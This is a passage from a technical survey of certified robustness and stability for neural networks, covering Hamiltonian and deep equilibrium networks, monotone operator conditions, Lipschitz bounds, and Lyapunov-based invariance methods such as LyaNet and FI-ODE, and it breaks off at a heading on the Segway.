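$$\hat q = q + hB^\top\sigma(Bp + b), \qquad \hat p = p - hC^\top\sigma(C\hat q + c).$$

Each update shifts one half of the state by the gradient of a function of the other half, so the update is symplectic for any weights and any $h$. This explicit form requires a *separable* energy, meaning a function of $p$ plus a function of $q$. Products of symplectic matrices are symplectic, so the lower bound on $\|M\|$ holds exactly for the discrete network.

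Galimberti and colleagues confirmed the effect experimentally by training a 32-layer network of this type to separate two interlocking crescents of points. It reached 100% accuracy, and the norms of the matrices $M$ stayed between 1 and 11 throughout. An ordinary 32-layer network without residual connections reached only 50%.

Hamiltonian networks show less of an advantage over residual networks. On a two-class spiral, Ehrhardt and colleagues found that both types of network reached 100% accuracy with 12 layers. On MNIST, Galimberti and colleagues report 98.38% accuracy with eight Hamiltonian layers, but those layers use ordinary Euler steps, which the guarantee does not cover.

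### Tests of robustness

Undamped Hamiltonian networks lost much of their accuracy when Zakwan and colleagues tested them on MNIST with added noise. The most favourable results come from graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. An attacker can add fake nodes to the graph or change its links.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* that a flow with a single attracting equilibrium draws the features of all classes together, and that a conservative flow avoids this. Their model HANG learns a Hamiltonian for the whole graph. A variant, HANG-quad, uses an energy designed to have Lyapunov-stable equilibria. The table compares both models with GRAND, a model based on heat diffusion, and GCN, a standard graph network. It gives accuracy in percent on Cora, a citation network, and Polblogs,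 a network of political blogs.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, injected nodes (PGD) | Polblogs, clean | Polblogs, 25% of links altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANG | 87.13 | 78.37 | 94.77 | 65.80 |
| HANG-quad | 79.68 | 79.05 | 94.63 | 86.89 |
| GRAND | 87.53 | 39.65 | 95.57 | 67.65 |
| GCN | 88.31 | 35.83 | 95.69 | 49.23 |

The two Hamiltonian models, HANG and HANG-quad, resist injected nodes far better than the others. When links are altered instead, HANG does slightly worse than GRAND, and only HANG-quad does clearly better than the rest, which is evidence against energy conservation as the explanation. These were transfer attacks, so a direct attack might do more damage.

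The theory provides no certificate either. Zhao and colleagues prove that states stay bounded if the energy goes to infinity as the norm of the state does. They apply this theorem to HANG, but HANG's energy does not meet the condition, because it passes the state through a tanh layer and is therefore bounded. Changing a link in the graph also changes the vector field, which a bound for perturbed initial states would not cover.

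Recent work mostly uses Hamiltonian networks to predict physical systems, where robustness means staying accurate over long simulations. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) compared a learned Hamiltonian with an ordinary network in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*. Over about 16 swings of a pendulum, the Hamiltonian model had 42 times less energy drift and 15.8 times less squared trajectory error. They note that their learned energy is not separable, so the usual symplectic guarantee for their integrator does not directly apply.

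In *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) warn that a network can perfectly conserve the energy it has learned even when that energy is wrong. They test on long simulations and on energy levels absent from the training data. *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2026) reports roughly tenfold better long-term accuracy on noisy oscillators, where the noise is part of the physical system, not a perturbation chosen to cause an error.

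### Adding damping

*Port-Hamiltonian* models add a damping matrix $R$ with no negative eigenvalues and an outside input $u$:

$$\dot x = (J - R)\nabla H + Gu, \qquad \dot H = -\nabla H^\top R\,\nabla H + \nabla H^\top Gu.$$

With no input, the energy $H$ cannot increase. *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) makes $H$ convex, which gives global asymptotic stability but allows only one equilibrium. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses a non-convex energy that grows quadratically far from the origin, which confines trajectories to a bounded region without forcing them all towards one point.

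Contraction requires enough damping to outweigh the stretching caused by $J$, so falling energy alone does not guarantee it. Zakwan and colleagues' condition on $\gamma$ ensures sufficient damping. They present the resulting bound, $\|M\| \le e^{-\rho t/2}$ over a time $t$, as a guarantee against exploding gradients, but it also forces gradients to vanish in long runs. In the earlier example with $\gamma = 5$, at most 1.1% of a gradient remains after ten units of time.

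Some directions shrink far more. In the two-dimensional version of that example, with second-derivative matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1.1, 0.1)$, the trace of the Jacobian is $-6$, so by $T = 1$ areas shrink to $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, of their original size. This ratio is the product of the singular values of $M$. The larger is about 0.6, so the smaller is about 0.004. Without damping, their product would be 1.

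## Deep equilibrium and monotone operator networks

In most of the classifiers discussed so far, the image sets the initial state, and a contracting flow gradually erases the differences between images. A *deep equilibrium network* avoids this by feeding the image into the vector field at every moment and using the state where the flow comes to rest.

Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced the model in 2019 as an infinitely deep network in which every layer has the same weights and receives the input again. Its hidden state $z$ solves

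$$z = \sigma(Wz + Ux + b),$$

and an output layer $W_oz + b_o$ computes the logits. Training differentiates this equation directly, so it does not have to store any intermediate layers.

The equation may have no solution or more than one. With a single ReLU neuron and $W = 2$, it becomes $z = \max(0, 2z + x)$, which has no solution for $x = 1$ and two solutions, 0 and 1, for $x = -1$.

### The output as a resting state

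The solutions are exactly the equilibria of

$$\dot z = -z + \sigma(Wz + Ux + b),$$

the firing-rate network analysed earlier, with $Ux$ added as a constant input. As noted earlier, a system that contracts on the whole space has exactly one equilibrium, so the network has one output for every $x$. The proof is short:

1. For a large enough $T$, the flow map $\phi_T$ shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1. Banach's fixed-point theorem then gives exactly one state $z^*$ with $\phi_T(z^*) = z^*$.
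2. For any other time $s$, $\phi_T(\phi_s(z^*)) = \phi_s(\phi_T(z^*)) = \phi_s(z^*)$, so $\phi_s(z^*)$ is also a fixed point of $\phi_T$.
3. Since there is only one, $\phi_s(z^*) = z^*$ for every $s$. The state $z^*$ never moves, and all other trajectories converge to it.

The starting state therefore has no effect on the output. The image is a constant input that determines the equilibrium, so a robustness certificate has to bound how far a perturbation of the image moves the equilibrium.

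Write the equation as $\dot z = f(z, x)$. Suppose that it contracts at rate $\lambda$ and that changing $x$ changes the velocity by at most $\ell$ times as much. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the resting states for the inputs $x$ and $x'$. The earlier bound for two trajectories with different inputs has one term for the starting states, which vanishes as $T$ grows, and one for the inputs, which tends to $\ell/\lambda$ times their difference. In the limit both trajectories are at rest, so

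$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{\ell}{\lambda}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The ratio $\ell/\lambda$ is the *steady-state gain*. For the network above, $\ell$ is at most $\|U\|$. Jafarpour and colleagues prove the same bound for general fixed-point equations in any norm. The bound contains no factor that decays with time, so running the network longer does not improve it.

### Monotone operator networks

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, guarantee a unique solution through the form of the weight matrix:

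$$W = (1 - m)I - A^\top A + B - B^\top, \qquad m > 0.$$

Training can choose $A$ and $B$ freely. For any vector $v$, the antisymmetric part $B - B^\top$ contributes nothing to $v^\top Wv$, which leaves

$$v^\top(I - W)v = m\|v\|^2 + \|Av\|^2 \ge m\|v\|^2.$$

Conversely, every matrix that satisfies this inequality has the form above. In terms of the logarithmic norm, the condition is $\mu_2(W) \le 1 - m$.

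Uniqueness and a Lipschitz bound follow from the same short calculation. Take solutions for two inputs, and let $\Delta z$ and $\Delta x$ be the differences between the states and between the inputs. The arguments of the activation differ by $\Delta v = W\Delta z + U\Delta x$. For slopes between 0 and 1, the inequality behind Gokhale and colleagues' test gives $\Delta z \cdot (\Delta v - \Delta z) \ge 0$. Substituting for $\Delta v$ gives

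$$m\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \Delta z \cdot (I - W)\Delta z \le \Delta z \cdot U\Delta x \le \|U\|\,\|\Delta z\|\,\|\Delta x\|.$$

The states therefore satisfy $\|\Delta z\| \le (\|U\|/m)\|\Delta x\|$, so equal inputs give equal states. Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021) give this bound in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*. They point out that the usual bounds for deep networks weaken as layers are added, whereas this one applies to a network of effectively infinite depth. Multiplying $\|U\|/m$ by $\|W_o\|$ gives a Lipschitz constant for the logits, and the margin then gives a certified radius as before.

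A larger $m$ does not necessarily enlarge the radius, for the same reason that stronger contraction does not. For example, with $W = (1 - m)I$ and ReLU activations, the solution is $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ux + b)/m$, so doubling $m$ halves both the Lipschitz constant and every feature.

### Solving for the equilibrium

Applying the layer repeatedly may fail even when the solution is unique. For $z = \max(0, 1 - 3z)$, the solution is $1/4$, but the iteration started at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Winston and Kolter therefore use *operator splitting*, which looks for a zero of a sum of two operators by treating each one separately. Here the first operator is the linear part

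$$F(z) = (I - W)z - Ux - b,$$

and the second encodes the activation. For ReLU, the second allows any non-positive value in a coordinate where $z_i = 0$ and only zero where $z_i > 0$. Both operators are *monotone*, meaning that the change in their value never points against the change in $z$.

*Forward-backward splitting* takes a step against $F$ and then applies the activation. For ReLU, the iteration is

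$$z \leftarrow \sigma\big(z - \alpha F(z)\big).$$

With $L = \|I - W\|$, each iteration multiplies the error by at most $\sqrt{1 - 2\alpha m + \alpha^2L^2}$, by the same calculation as for Euler steps of a contracting vector field. The error therefore shrinks whenever $\alpha < 2m/L^2$, and this contraction also proves that a solution exists. In the one-neuron example, starting from 0 with $\alpha = 1/4$ reaches the solution in one iteration.

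*Peaceman–Rachford splitting* solves a linear system with the matrix $I + \alpha(I - W)$ in each iteration. It converges for every $\alpha > 0$ and usually needs fewer iterations. The solver can compute the inverse once and reuse it for a batch of images. For convolutions, Fourier transforms keep the computation manageable.

On CIFAR-10, Winston and Kolter compared networks with about 170,000 parameters. Their best small model reached 74.0% accuracy, while a neural ODE reached 55.3% and an augmented neural ODE, which has extra state dimensions, reached 58.9%. Their model trained in 1.4 hours, the neural ODE in 4.4, and the augmented neural ODE in 3.3. Ordinary deep equilibrium networks of the same structure diverged within the first few epochs.

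### Choosing the Lipschitz constant before training

The monotonicity condition rejects some harmless networks. Let the second of two neurons feed the first with weight 3:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This network is feedforward, so computing $z_2$ and then $z_1$ always gives exactly one solution. However, the symmetric part of $I - W$ has an eigenvalue of $-0.5$, so no positive $m$ exists.

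Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, remove this limitation with a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ of positive weights. Their condition for a unique solution is

$$2\Lambda - \Lambda W - W^\top\Lambda \succ 0,$$

where $X \succ 0$ means that all eigenvalues of $X$ are positive. The example passes with $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(1, 3)$. To enforce a chosen Lipschitz constant $\gamma$ from image to logits, they strengthen the condition to

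$$2\Lambda - \Lambda W - W^\top\Lambda - \frac1\gamma W_o^\top W_o - \frac1\gamma\Lambda UU^\top\Lambda \succ 0.$$

To see why this works, multiply by $\Delta z$ on both sides and replace $W\Delta z$ with $\Delta v - U\Delta x$. Writing $\Delta y = W_o\Delta z$ for the change in the logits, we get

$$\frac1\gamma\|\Delta y\|^2 + \frac1\gamma\|U^\top\Lambda\Delta z\|^2 \le 2\Delta z^\top\Lambda(\Delta z - \Delta v) + 2\Delta z^\top\Lambda U\Delta x.$$

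The first term on the right is at most zero because of the activation's slopes. The second is at most $\frac1\gamma\|U^\top\Lambda\Delta z\|^2 + \gamma\|\Delta x\|^2$. Cancelling the common term leaves $\|\Delta y\| \le \gamma\|\Delta x\|$.

If $\Lambda$ is a multiple of the identity, the condition holds for every $\gamma$ above $\|W_o\|\|U\|/m$, which recovers the earlier product bound. Other choices of $\Lambda$ can give a smaller constant. As in Winston and Kolter's model, $W$ can be written in terms of free matrices so that the condition always holds, and training then needs no projections or penalties.

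The table gives Revay and colleagues' MNIST results. They computed the observed constants by attacking the networks, so these are lower bounds on the true Lipschitz constants.

| Network | Error, clean (%) | Error, attacks of length up to 5 (%) | Guaranteed constant | Observed constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained equilibrium network | 2.08 | 48.75 | none | 239 |
| Monotone operator network | 2.04 | 55.8 | not reported | 7.75 |
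| Lipschitz-bounded, $\gamma = 5$ | 1.81 | 46.4 | 5 | 2.91 |
| Lipschitz-bounded, $\gamma = 1$ | 2.36 | 19.4 | 1 | 0.865 |
| Lipschitz-bounded, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 7.41 | 14.4 | 0.2 | 0.184 |

For $\gamma \le 1$, the guarantee is at most 16% above a value that the network reaches, so a better bound could be only slightly lower. The errors under attack are less informative because the attack was a Euclidean version of the single-step FGSM. At $\gamma = 0.2$, a perturbation of length 5 moves the logits by at most 1, so the bound certifies every correctly classified image with a margin above $\sqrt 2$. Revay and colleagues do not report how many images have such a margin.

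Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023) show in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* that this model includes monotone operator networks as special cases, along with several layers designed for ordinary networks, such as the convex potential layers discussed earlier.

### A unique equilibrium without contraction

Revay and colleagues also state that their condition makes the related equation $\dot v = -v + W\sigma(v) + Ux + b$ contracting in some constant weighted Euclidean norm. This is not true in general. Take ReLU activations and

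$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ -3 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which satisfies even the stricter monotonicity condition, with $m = 1$. Consider a norm $\sqrt{v^\top Pv}$, and let $p$ and $r$ be the diagonal entries of $P$. Contraction where only the first neuron is active requires $p > \frac94r$. Where only the second is active, it requires $r > \frac94p$. No $P$ satisfies both.

The network still has a unique output for every image, since the splitting argument doesn't depend on the differential equation. Trajectories also converge to the equilibrium when the input is constant, by the result that Kozachkov and Slotine reviewed. The Lipschitz bound $\|U\|/m$ remains valid because it compares only equilibria. Nearby trajectories may separate before they converge, but this doesn't affect a classifier that uses only the equilibrium.

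### Equilibrium networks in the infinity norm

Jafarpour and colleagues require $\mu_\infty(W) < 1$ instead, possibly with diagonal weights. To keep $\mu_\infty(W) \le \gamma$ during training for a chosen $\gamma < 1$, they start from an arbitrary matrix $T$, subtract from each diagonal entry the sum of the absolute values in its row, and add $\gamma$.

They compute the equilibrium with the *average iteration*

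$$z \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)z + \alpha\,\sigma(Wz + Ux + b),$$

which is an Euler step of length $\alpha$ for the differential equation. With $D$ for the activation slopes $d_i$ as before, the step has the Jacobian $(1 - \alpha)I + \alpha DW$. If $w$ is the most negative diagonal entry of $W$, or zero if there is none, then every diagonal entry of this Jacobian is nonnegative as long as $\alpha \le 1/(1 - w)$. Its infinity norm is then at most

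$$1 - \alpha\big(1 - \max\{0, \mu_\infty(W)\}\big).$$

For the earlier two-neuron matrix with diagonal entries $-2$ and $-1.5$, the step size $\alpha = 1/3$ gives the best guaranteed convergence rate, and each iteration shrinks the error to at most two thirds of its previous value.

Jafarpour and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant from image to state by $\|U\|_\infty/(1 - \max\{0, \mu_\infty(W)\})$, which is the steady-state gain in the infinity norm. When $\mu_\infty(W)$ is negative, this is needlessly large, because it combines the slowest contraction, which occurs at inactive neurons, with the full effect of the input, which occurs only at active ones. To avoid this, let $i$ be the coordinate in which the two states differ most, and let $r_i$ be its row value. Then

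$$|\Delta z_i| \le d_i\big(r_i|\Delta z_i| + \|U\|_\infty\|\Delta x\|_\infty\big).$$

If $d_i = 0$, the states are equal. Otherwise, dividing by $d_i$ can only increase the left-hand side, so

$$\|\Delta z\|_\infty \le \frac{\|U\|_\infty}{1 - \mu_\infty(W)}\,\|\Delta x\|_\infty.$$

This has the same form as the Euclidean bound $\|U\|/m$, since the largest possible $m$ is $1 - \mu_2(W)$. For the two-neuron matrix, with $\mu_\infty(W) = -0.5$, it reduces the bound by a third.

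The published conditions and bounds compare as follows:

| Network | Condition on $W$ | Solver | Lipschitz bound for the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone operator | $\mu_2(W) \le 1 - m$ | operator splitting | $\|W_o\|_2\|U\|_2/m$ |
| Lipschitz-bounded | matrix inequality with $\Lambda$ | operator splitting | the chosen $\gamma$ |
| Infinity-norm | $\mu_\infty(W) < 1$ | average iteration | $\|W_o\|_\infty\|U\|_\infty/(1 - \max\{0, \mu_\infty(W)\})$ |

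On MNIST, with 100 neurons, the infinity-norm network had a mean best accuracy of 97.72%, compared with 97.62% for the monotone operator network. Penalising the Lipschitz bound during training lowered the bound by two orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, the infinity-norm networks also had higher certified accuracy for pixel shifts, although the comparison favours them because Jafarpour and colleagues converted the monotone operator network's bound from the Euclidean norm.

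### Certifying individual images

A global Lipschitz constant covers all images, so it includes sensitivities that may be impossible near a particular one. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, instead solve an optimisation problem for each image. They use the fact that $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ is equivalent to three polynomial conditions:

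$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge v, \qquad z(z - v) = 0.$$

The most damaging perturbation maximises the logit of a wrong class minus that of the correct one, subject to these conditions and a limit on the perturbation's size. Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard in general, but a semidefinite program gives an upper bound on the maximum. If the bound is negative for every wrong class, the image is certified. A deep equilibrium network suits this method because it has only one hidden layer, however deep the equivalent ordinary network would be.

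Chen and colleagues tested a monotone operator network with 87 neurons and $m = 20$ on the first 100 MNIST test images. They also tried two other semidefinite programs, one that encloses all possible outputs in an ellipsoid and one that bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The table gives the percentage of images that each method certified and the percentage that withstood PGD attacks.

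| Perturbation | Per-image program | Ellipsoid | Lipschitz program | Pabbaraju bound | Withstood PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 0.1 | 99 | 99 | 91 | 91 | 99 |
| Pixel shifts up to 0.01 | 99 | 92 | 24 | 0 | 99 |
| Pixel shifts up to 0.05 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Pixel shifts up to 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

For Euclidean perturbations, the simple bound is almost as tight as those that require more computation. The Lipschitz program lowers the constant only from 4.80 to 4.67. The certified shares of 91% could be somewhat higher, because Chen and colleagues' margin test uses the factor 2 instead of $\sqrt 2$.

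For pixel shifts, converting the Euclidean bound introduces a factor of 28, and the Lipschitz program lowers the resulting constant from over 820 to under 110. The per-image program does better, but at a shift of 0.05 it leaves 58 images neither certified nor successfully attacked. It takes about 1,350 seconds per image, while the Lipschitz program runs once for all images in about 1,500 seconds.

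*Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Müller et al., 2021) describes existing methods as either imprecise or hard to scale. Its verifier applies the fixed-point iteration to sets of states instead of single states. The publication page for Chen and colleagues' paper now names this verifier as the state of the art.

A cheaper alternative for pixel shifts computes a box around the equilibrium. Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, build a second network with twice as many neurons, which hold a lower bound $\underline z$ and an upper bound $\overline z$ for each original neuron. Let $W^+$ contain the diagonal and the positive off-diagonal entries of $W$, and let $W^-$ contain the negative off-diagonal entries. Split $U$ into its positive and negative entries. The lower bounds satisfy

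$$\underline z = \sigma\big(W^+\underline z + W^-\overline z + U^+\underline x + U^-\overline x + b\big),$$

and the equation for $\overline z$ swaps the lower and upper values. An inhibiting neuron contributes its upper bound to the lower bound of its target, because the target is lowest when its inhibitor is most active.

Each row of the larger network has the same diagonal entry and the same absolute values as the corresponding row of the original. The condition $\mu_\infty(W) < 1$ therefore guarantees that the larger network also has a unique solution, and the average iteration converges to it. This solution defines a box that contains the equilibrium for every image in the input box.

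Keeping the diagonal in $W^+$ makes the bounds much tighter. Suppose $z = \max(0, x - 3z)$ and $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The lower bound solves $\underline z = 0.9 - 3\underline z$, which gives 0.225, and the upper bound is 0.275. Both are exact. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $z$ as unrelated and iterates to the interval from 0 to 1.1.

Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed both Lipschitz bounds and interval propagation in tests on MNIST with a pre-trained infinity-norm network. They also found that comparing separate interval bounds on the logits gave conservative results, so they introduced a variable for the relative size of two logits to get tighter ones.

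### Rounded weights and faster solvers

Recent work applies the same margins to problems other than adversarial images. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, ask what happens when low-precision hardware rounds the weights. If rounding changes $W$ by $\Delta W$, then $m$ falls by at most $\|\Delta W\|$, so $\|\Delta W\| < m$ guarantees that the rounded network still has a unique equilibrium. The proof of the Lipschitz bound, with $\Delta W\tilde z$ in place of $U\Delta x$, also limits how far the equilibrium moves:

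$$\|\tilde z - z\| \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{m}\,\|\tilde z\|,$$

where $\tilde z$ is the new equilibrium.

Their MNIST network had 98.22% accuracy and a margin of $m = 0.227$. With weights rounded to three or four bits, the solver failed to converge. It converged at five bits, even though $\|\Delta W\|$ was 1.25 times $m$, because the rounded network still had a margin of 0.045. At eight bits, accuracy was 98.24%. Training with rounded weights made the solver converge at four bits, with 96.78% accuracy and a margin of 0.006.

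Li and colleagues describe $m > 0$ as necessary for a well-defined network, but the feedforward example above has a unique solution without it. When their four-bit network failed, its margin was $-0.142$, so the solver was no longer guaranteed to converge, but the equilibrium may still have existed.

*Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) uses a Lipschitz condition to make the solver faster. It restructures an image classifier so that suitable hyperparameters guarantee convergence in inference and training, and reports speedups of up to 4.75 times.

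### When a finite run is close enough

A neural ODE that stops at time $T$ approximates its resting state only if it runs long enough. Two trajectories of a system that contracts at rate $\lambda$ approach each other at a speed of at least $\lambda$ times their distance, so their velocities differ by at least that much. Since the equilibrium $z^*$ has zero velocity, its distance from the starting state $z(0)$ is at most the initial speed divided by $\lambda$. Hence

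$$\|z(T) - z^*\| \le \frac{e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}\,\|f(z(0), x)\|.$$

We can evaluate this bound without knowing $z^*$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and an initial speed of 2, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 after about 12 units of time. The usual choice of $T = 1$ is generally too short. Even at rate 1, the highest rate that the leak term guarantees for slopes in $[0, 1]$, 37% of the initial distance may remain, and reducing that to 1% requires $T = 4.6$.

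Multiplying the vector field by 10 makes the system settle ten times faster without moving the equilibrium. The steady-state gain also stays the same, because $\ell$ and $\lambda$ both grow tenfold.

The approximation is useful only if the image enters the vector field. If it sets only the initial state, a contracting flow has the same resting state for every image. When the image is a constant input and every run starts from the same state, the earlier bound for changed inputs gives a Lipschitz constant of

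$$\frac{\ell}{\lambda}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda T}\big)$$

at time $T$. This never exceeds the steady-state gain, so a certificate based on the gain also covers a run that stops early, provided that it uses the margin at time $T$.

The equilibrium also avoids a difficulty of the contracting classifiers, whose guarantees may not hold under numerical integration. The fixed points of an average iteration with any positive $\alpha$ are exactly the equilibria of the differential equation, so a coarse step can prevent convergence but cannot change the equilibrium. The only remaining error comes from stopping the solver early. If the velocity at the final iterate has length $\epsilon$, that iterate is within $\epsilon/\lambda$ of the equilibrium. A certificate for the computed output must subtract the effect of this error from the margin twice, once for the original image and once for the perturbed one.

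## Invariant sets from Lyapunov functions

An equilibrium network uses only the equilibrium of its flow. A controller must keep the system safe along its whole trajectory, and a moving vehicle may never come to rest, so the relevant property for control is forward invariance.

### Nagumo's condition

As noted earlier, it is enough to check the boundary of the set. The sublevel set $V(x) \le c$ of a differentiable function $V$ is forward invariant if the velocity never points outwards there:

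$$\dot V = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) \le 0 \quad\text{wherever}\quad V(x) = c.$$

Mitio Nagumo published the general theorem in 1942. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) gives this version for sublevel sets and states that the condition is necessary and sufficient.

If $\dot V$ is strictly negative on the boundary, no trajectory can leave the set. A trajectory that left would have a last moment inside, at which $V = c$. But $V$ is falling at that moment, so the trajectory is still inside just afterwards, a contradiction. If $\dot V$ can also be zero, we can replace $f$ with $f - \epsilon\nabla V$ for a small $\epsilon > 0$. This makes $\dot V$ negative on the boundary, so the modified trajectories stay in the set. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, they approach the original trajectories, which must also stay in the set because it is closed.

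This argument needs the gradient of $V$ to be nonzero on the boundary, as Huang and colleagues state explicitly. For example, with $\dot x = 1$, $V = x^3$ and $c = 0$, the rate $\dot V = 3x^2$ is zero at the boundary point $x = 0$, yet the trajectory passes through it. Solutions must also be unique, which a Lipschitz vector field guarantees.

A box has corners, where no single gradient describes the boundary, so the general theorem uses the *tangent cone*, which contains the directions that point into the set or along its boundary. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) states that a closed set is forward invariant exactly when the velocity at every boundary point lies in this cone. With this definition of the cone, the set only needs to be closed, although *Positive Invariance Condition for Continuous Dynamical Systems Based on Nagumo Theorem* (2022) calls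 convexity critical to the theorem.

The proof does not depend on when a trajectory reaches the boundary. If the vector field does not change with time, checking each boundary state once is therefore enough for all future times. Otherwise, each boundary state needs checking at every time.

A sublevel set may also consist of several separate pieces. Trajectories are continuous, so they cannot jump between pieces, and it is enough to check the boundary of the piece that contains the starting states. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) therefore verifies a set by tracing the boundary of a single piece.

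### What invariance leaves open

The sign of $\dot V$ on the boundary of a set places few constraints on the dynamics inside it, as the equation $\dot x = x - x^3$ shows. With $V = x^2$, the rate $\dot V$ is $-24$ at $x = \pm 2$, so the interval from $-2$ to 2 is forward invariant. Inside it, $V$ rises wherever $0 < |x| < 1$, and trajectories on either side of 0 separate. The flow map over time $T$ has Lipschitz constant $e^T$ on this interval, so invariance alone gives no useful bound on the distance between trajectories.

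The invariance proof also does not determine the reachable set. By $T = 1$, trajectories from the whole interval lie between $-1.055$ and $1.055$, but the proof shows only that they stay between $-2$ and $2$. A flowpipe could show that the set has shrunk.

Exponential decay is a much stronger requirement. If $\dot V \le -\kappa V$ holds throughout the region, every smaller sublevel set is also invariant. The weaker condition in *Learn Locally, Extend Globally* (2026) still applies to the interior. If $V > 0$ and $\dot V < 0$ everywhere in a compact piece except at the equilibrium, that piece is invariant and lies inside the basin of attraction.

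An intermediate option is to check that $V$ decreases throughout the band between two levels $c_1 < c_2$. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) shows that both sublevel sets are then invariant and that every trajectory in the larger one reaches the smaller one in finite time. Invariance holds however thin the band is. Checking only the band avoids the neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where $\dot V$ approaches zero and its sign is hard to confirm numerically.

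### LyaNet and the classification loss

All of these conditions need a function $V$. For a classifier, Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, use the loss itself. They define $V_y(\eta)$ as the cross-entropy loss of the prediction that the output layer makes from state $\eta$ when the correct class is $y$. Ordinary training lowers this loss only at the end of the run. LyaNet trains it to fall exponentially throughout, by penalising

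$$\max\big\{0,\; \nabla V_y(\eta)\cdot f(\eta, x, t) + \kappa V_y(\eta)\big\}.$$

The vector field takes the image $x$ as an input, and every run starts from the zero state. The main algorithm evaluates the penalty at random states and times, so training does not have to solve the differential equation. About 500 samples per step were enough for a 100-dimensional state.

If the inequality held everywhere, it would imply robustness. Let $L$ bound how fast $\dot V_y$ changes with the image. A perturbation of size $\bar\varepsilon$ adds at most $L\bar\varepsilon$ to the rate, which gives

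$$V_y(\eta(1)) \le e^{-\kappa}V_y(\eta(0)) + \frac{L\bar\varepsilon}{\kappa}\big(1 - e^{-\kappa}\big).$$

The prediction is correct whenever this is below $\log 2$, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. Suppose the run starts with equal probabilities for ten classes, so the initial loss is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. The decay rate $\kappa$ must then exceed 1.2 to certify any perturbation at all. With $\kappa = 2$, the certified radius is about $0.88/L$.

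A low penalty on samples does not establish the inequality elsewhere. In the 100-dimensional case, the samples come from a cube with $2^{100}$ corners, so 500 of them leave almost all of it unexamined. We can extend the result at a sample to nearby states only if we can bound how fast $\dot V$ changes. If $\dot V = -0.1$ at a state and $\dot V$ has a Lipschitz constant of 10, then $\dot V$ is negative within a distance of 0.01. If the constant is 1,000, that distance is 0.0001. The theory also concerns labelled training images, and Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues leave generalisation and imperfect minimisation to future work.

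In their tests, LyaNet helped much more against some attacks than others. Under ten-step PGD with pixel shifts of up to 8/255, it lowered the error rate from 77.9% to 46.33% on FashionMNIST and from 75.7% to 58.97% on CIFAR-10, compared with the same architecture trained normally. For perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, the CIFAR-10 error barely changed, from 38.91% to 38.25%. As described earlier, LyaNet misclassified almost every image under AutoAttack with larger pixel shifts.

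### FI-ODE and the robust boundary condition

FI-ODE, by Huang and colleagues, adds the missing proof. It requires a margin on the boundary of the set:

$$\nabla V(\eta)\cdot f(\eta, x) \le -\bar\varepsilon\,L_V L_f \quad\text{wherever}\quad V(\eta) = c.$$

Here $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V$, and $L_f$ is that of the vector field as a function of $x$. Changing $x$ by at most $\bar\varepsilon$ changes the velocity by at most $L_f\bar\varepsilon$. Since the gradient of $V$ has length at most $L_V$, $\dot V$ rises by at most $\bar\varepsilon L_V L_f$. Therefore $\dot V$ remains at or below zero, so Nagumo's theorem applies to the perturbed equation.

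Training uses LyaNet's penalty with two changes. One limits the network's Lipschitz constant, because a large constant would make the required margin unattainable. The other adaptively concentrates samples on the states that matter for the certificate. In control problems, the samples follow the boundary as $V$ changes during training. For images, they start spread over all states and then shift towards the region of the correct class.

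Certification happens after training:

1. Cover the boundary with a grid of points.
2. Check the inequality at every grid point.
3. Bound how much its left-hand side can change between grid points.

For $V = \eta^\top P\eta$, the grid starts as a regular lattice with spacing $r$ in all $n$ dimensions. Every boundary point lies within $\sqrt n\,r/2$ of a lattice point. Over that distance, $\sqrt V$ changes by at most $\sqrt{\lambda_1 n}\,r/2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $P$. The algorithm can therefore discard every lattice point where $\sqrt V$ differs from $\sqrt c$ by more than this amount, and the remaining points still cover the boundary.

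A Lipschitz constant gives the simplest bound for the third step. The alternative is CROWN, a verifier that bounds each layer's output above and below by linear functions of the input. It takes longer but usually gives tighter bounds, because it uses the weights that matter near each grid point instead of a worst case over all states.

### The Segway

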